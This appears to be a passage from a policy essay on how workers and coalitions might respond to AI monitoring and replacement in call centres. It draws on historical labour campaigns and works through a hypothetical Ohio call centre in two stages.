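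A government can partly solve this by regulating the sale instead of the workplace. California's new Right to Human Customer Service Act requires large businesses operating in the state to give customers timely access to a human agent, according to the CWA. A company cannot escape that duty by moving its software abroad, but it could perhaps use agents in Manila to comply. A bipartisan bill in Congress would deny federal grants and loans to companies that move call-centre jobs overseas. Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*.

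The economist Joachim Voth, who studied the Swing riots with Bruno Caprettini, doubts that AI will produce comparable unrest. In his view, large numbers of people with strong shared interests would have to lose their jobs at the same time and in the same place. Wyler (2026), in *What history can teach us about AI backlash*, quotes him asking what an office worker at an insurer has in common with a skilled programmer. But a coalition can pass a law without meeting all the conditions for a riot, since its members can live in different places and want different things, provided they support the same clause.

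Organisation still helps, but most American workers have no union. Even among union members, only about 38 per cent reported a contract provision on automated management or surveillance, according to Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). The most common provisions only require notice.

Workers displaced by AI should find it far easier to win income support than the weavers did. Workers can now vote, and modern governments have accepted in principle much of what Parliament refused the weavers, since they already set minimum wages and pay unemployment benefits. But benefits that make unemployment bearable may also reduce the pressure for stronger measures.

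The method is also weak because it draws mainly on successful campaigns. Suppose that eight of ten successful campaigns had friendly employers, but so did 72 of 90 failed ones. The share would be 80 per cent in both groups, so friendly employers would seem important only if one ignored the failures. The weavers and croppers provide some check on this error, but two failures cannot show which of seven conditions mattered most.

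### A call centre in two stages

Suppose a company employs 400 people at one site in Ohio to answer calls for a health insurer. It installs AI that scores every call and connects the next caller as soon as the last one hangs up. Each agent works for 420 minutes a day, and an average call takes six minutes. Agents used to have a minute between calls and took 60 a day, but now they take 70.

Staff at LanguageLine, an interpreting company owned by Teleperformance, describe similar pressure. Thompson (2026) reports in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* that they complain of heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

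A law could restore the minute's pause. The company would then need about 467 agents to handle the same number of calls, adding $2.3 million a year to its costs at the average American wage. An inspector could use the call log to check whether the company was following the rule, without judging whether any particular score was fair.

In the second stage, AI answers the routine calls and the company cuts its staff to 200. It dismisses 120 people and does not replace another 80 who leave. This saves $6.9 million a year in wages, before the cost of the software.

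| Group | When AI monitors the staff | When AI replaces half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nearly all want limits | Those who stay and those who go have different interests |
| Callers | Want an agent who has time to listen | Some like quick answers; those with complicated claims want a person |
| Rival call centres | Those that already allow pauses would gain from the law | Those that still rely on people would gain from a right to human service |
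| The insurer | Wants low prices but few complaints | Gains if the call centre charges less |
| Local politicians and shops | Little at stake | Lose jobs and customers |
| Privacy campaigners | Object to constant recording | Little at stake |

At the monitoring stage, the agents, patients' groups, privacy campaigners and a few rival companies could all support the pause. This looks much like the ten-hours coalition, which also included employers who wanted to stop others from undercutting them. The victims are easy to find, since all 400 work at the same site.

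At the replacement stage, the company has three times as much money at stake and fewer united opponents. The 120 dismissed workers look for new jobs separately, and nobody can name the 80 people it would otherwise have hired. A ban on replacing agents would probably attract little support beyond the agents themselves. A right to speak to a human could unite agents with older and sicker callers, but it would save only the jobs needed to serve callers who insisted on a human. Local politicians of both parties might back notice, retraining and longer benefits, and the company might not object if taxpayers paid.

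The first stage can also make the second easier. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that firms train AI on the recorded work of their own experts. The calls that the company records to monitor its agents could therefore train the software that replaces them. The agents would do best to bargain over both stages while all 400 still work there. The DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University describes union agreements that already limit monitoring, including one that forbids keyword searches of calls, and others that entitle a call-centre worker who loses their job to move to another position in the company.
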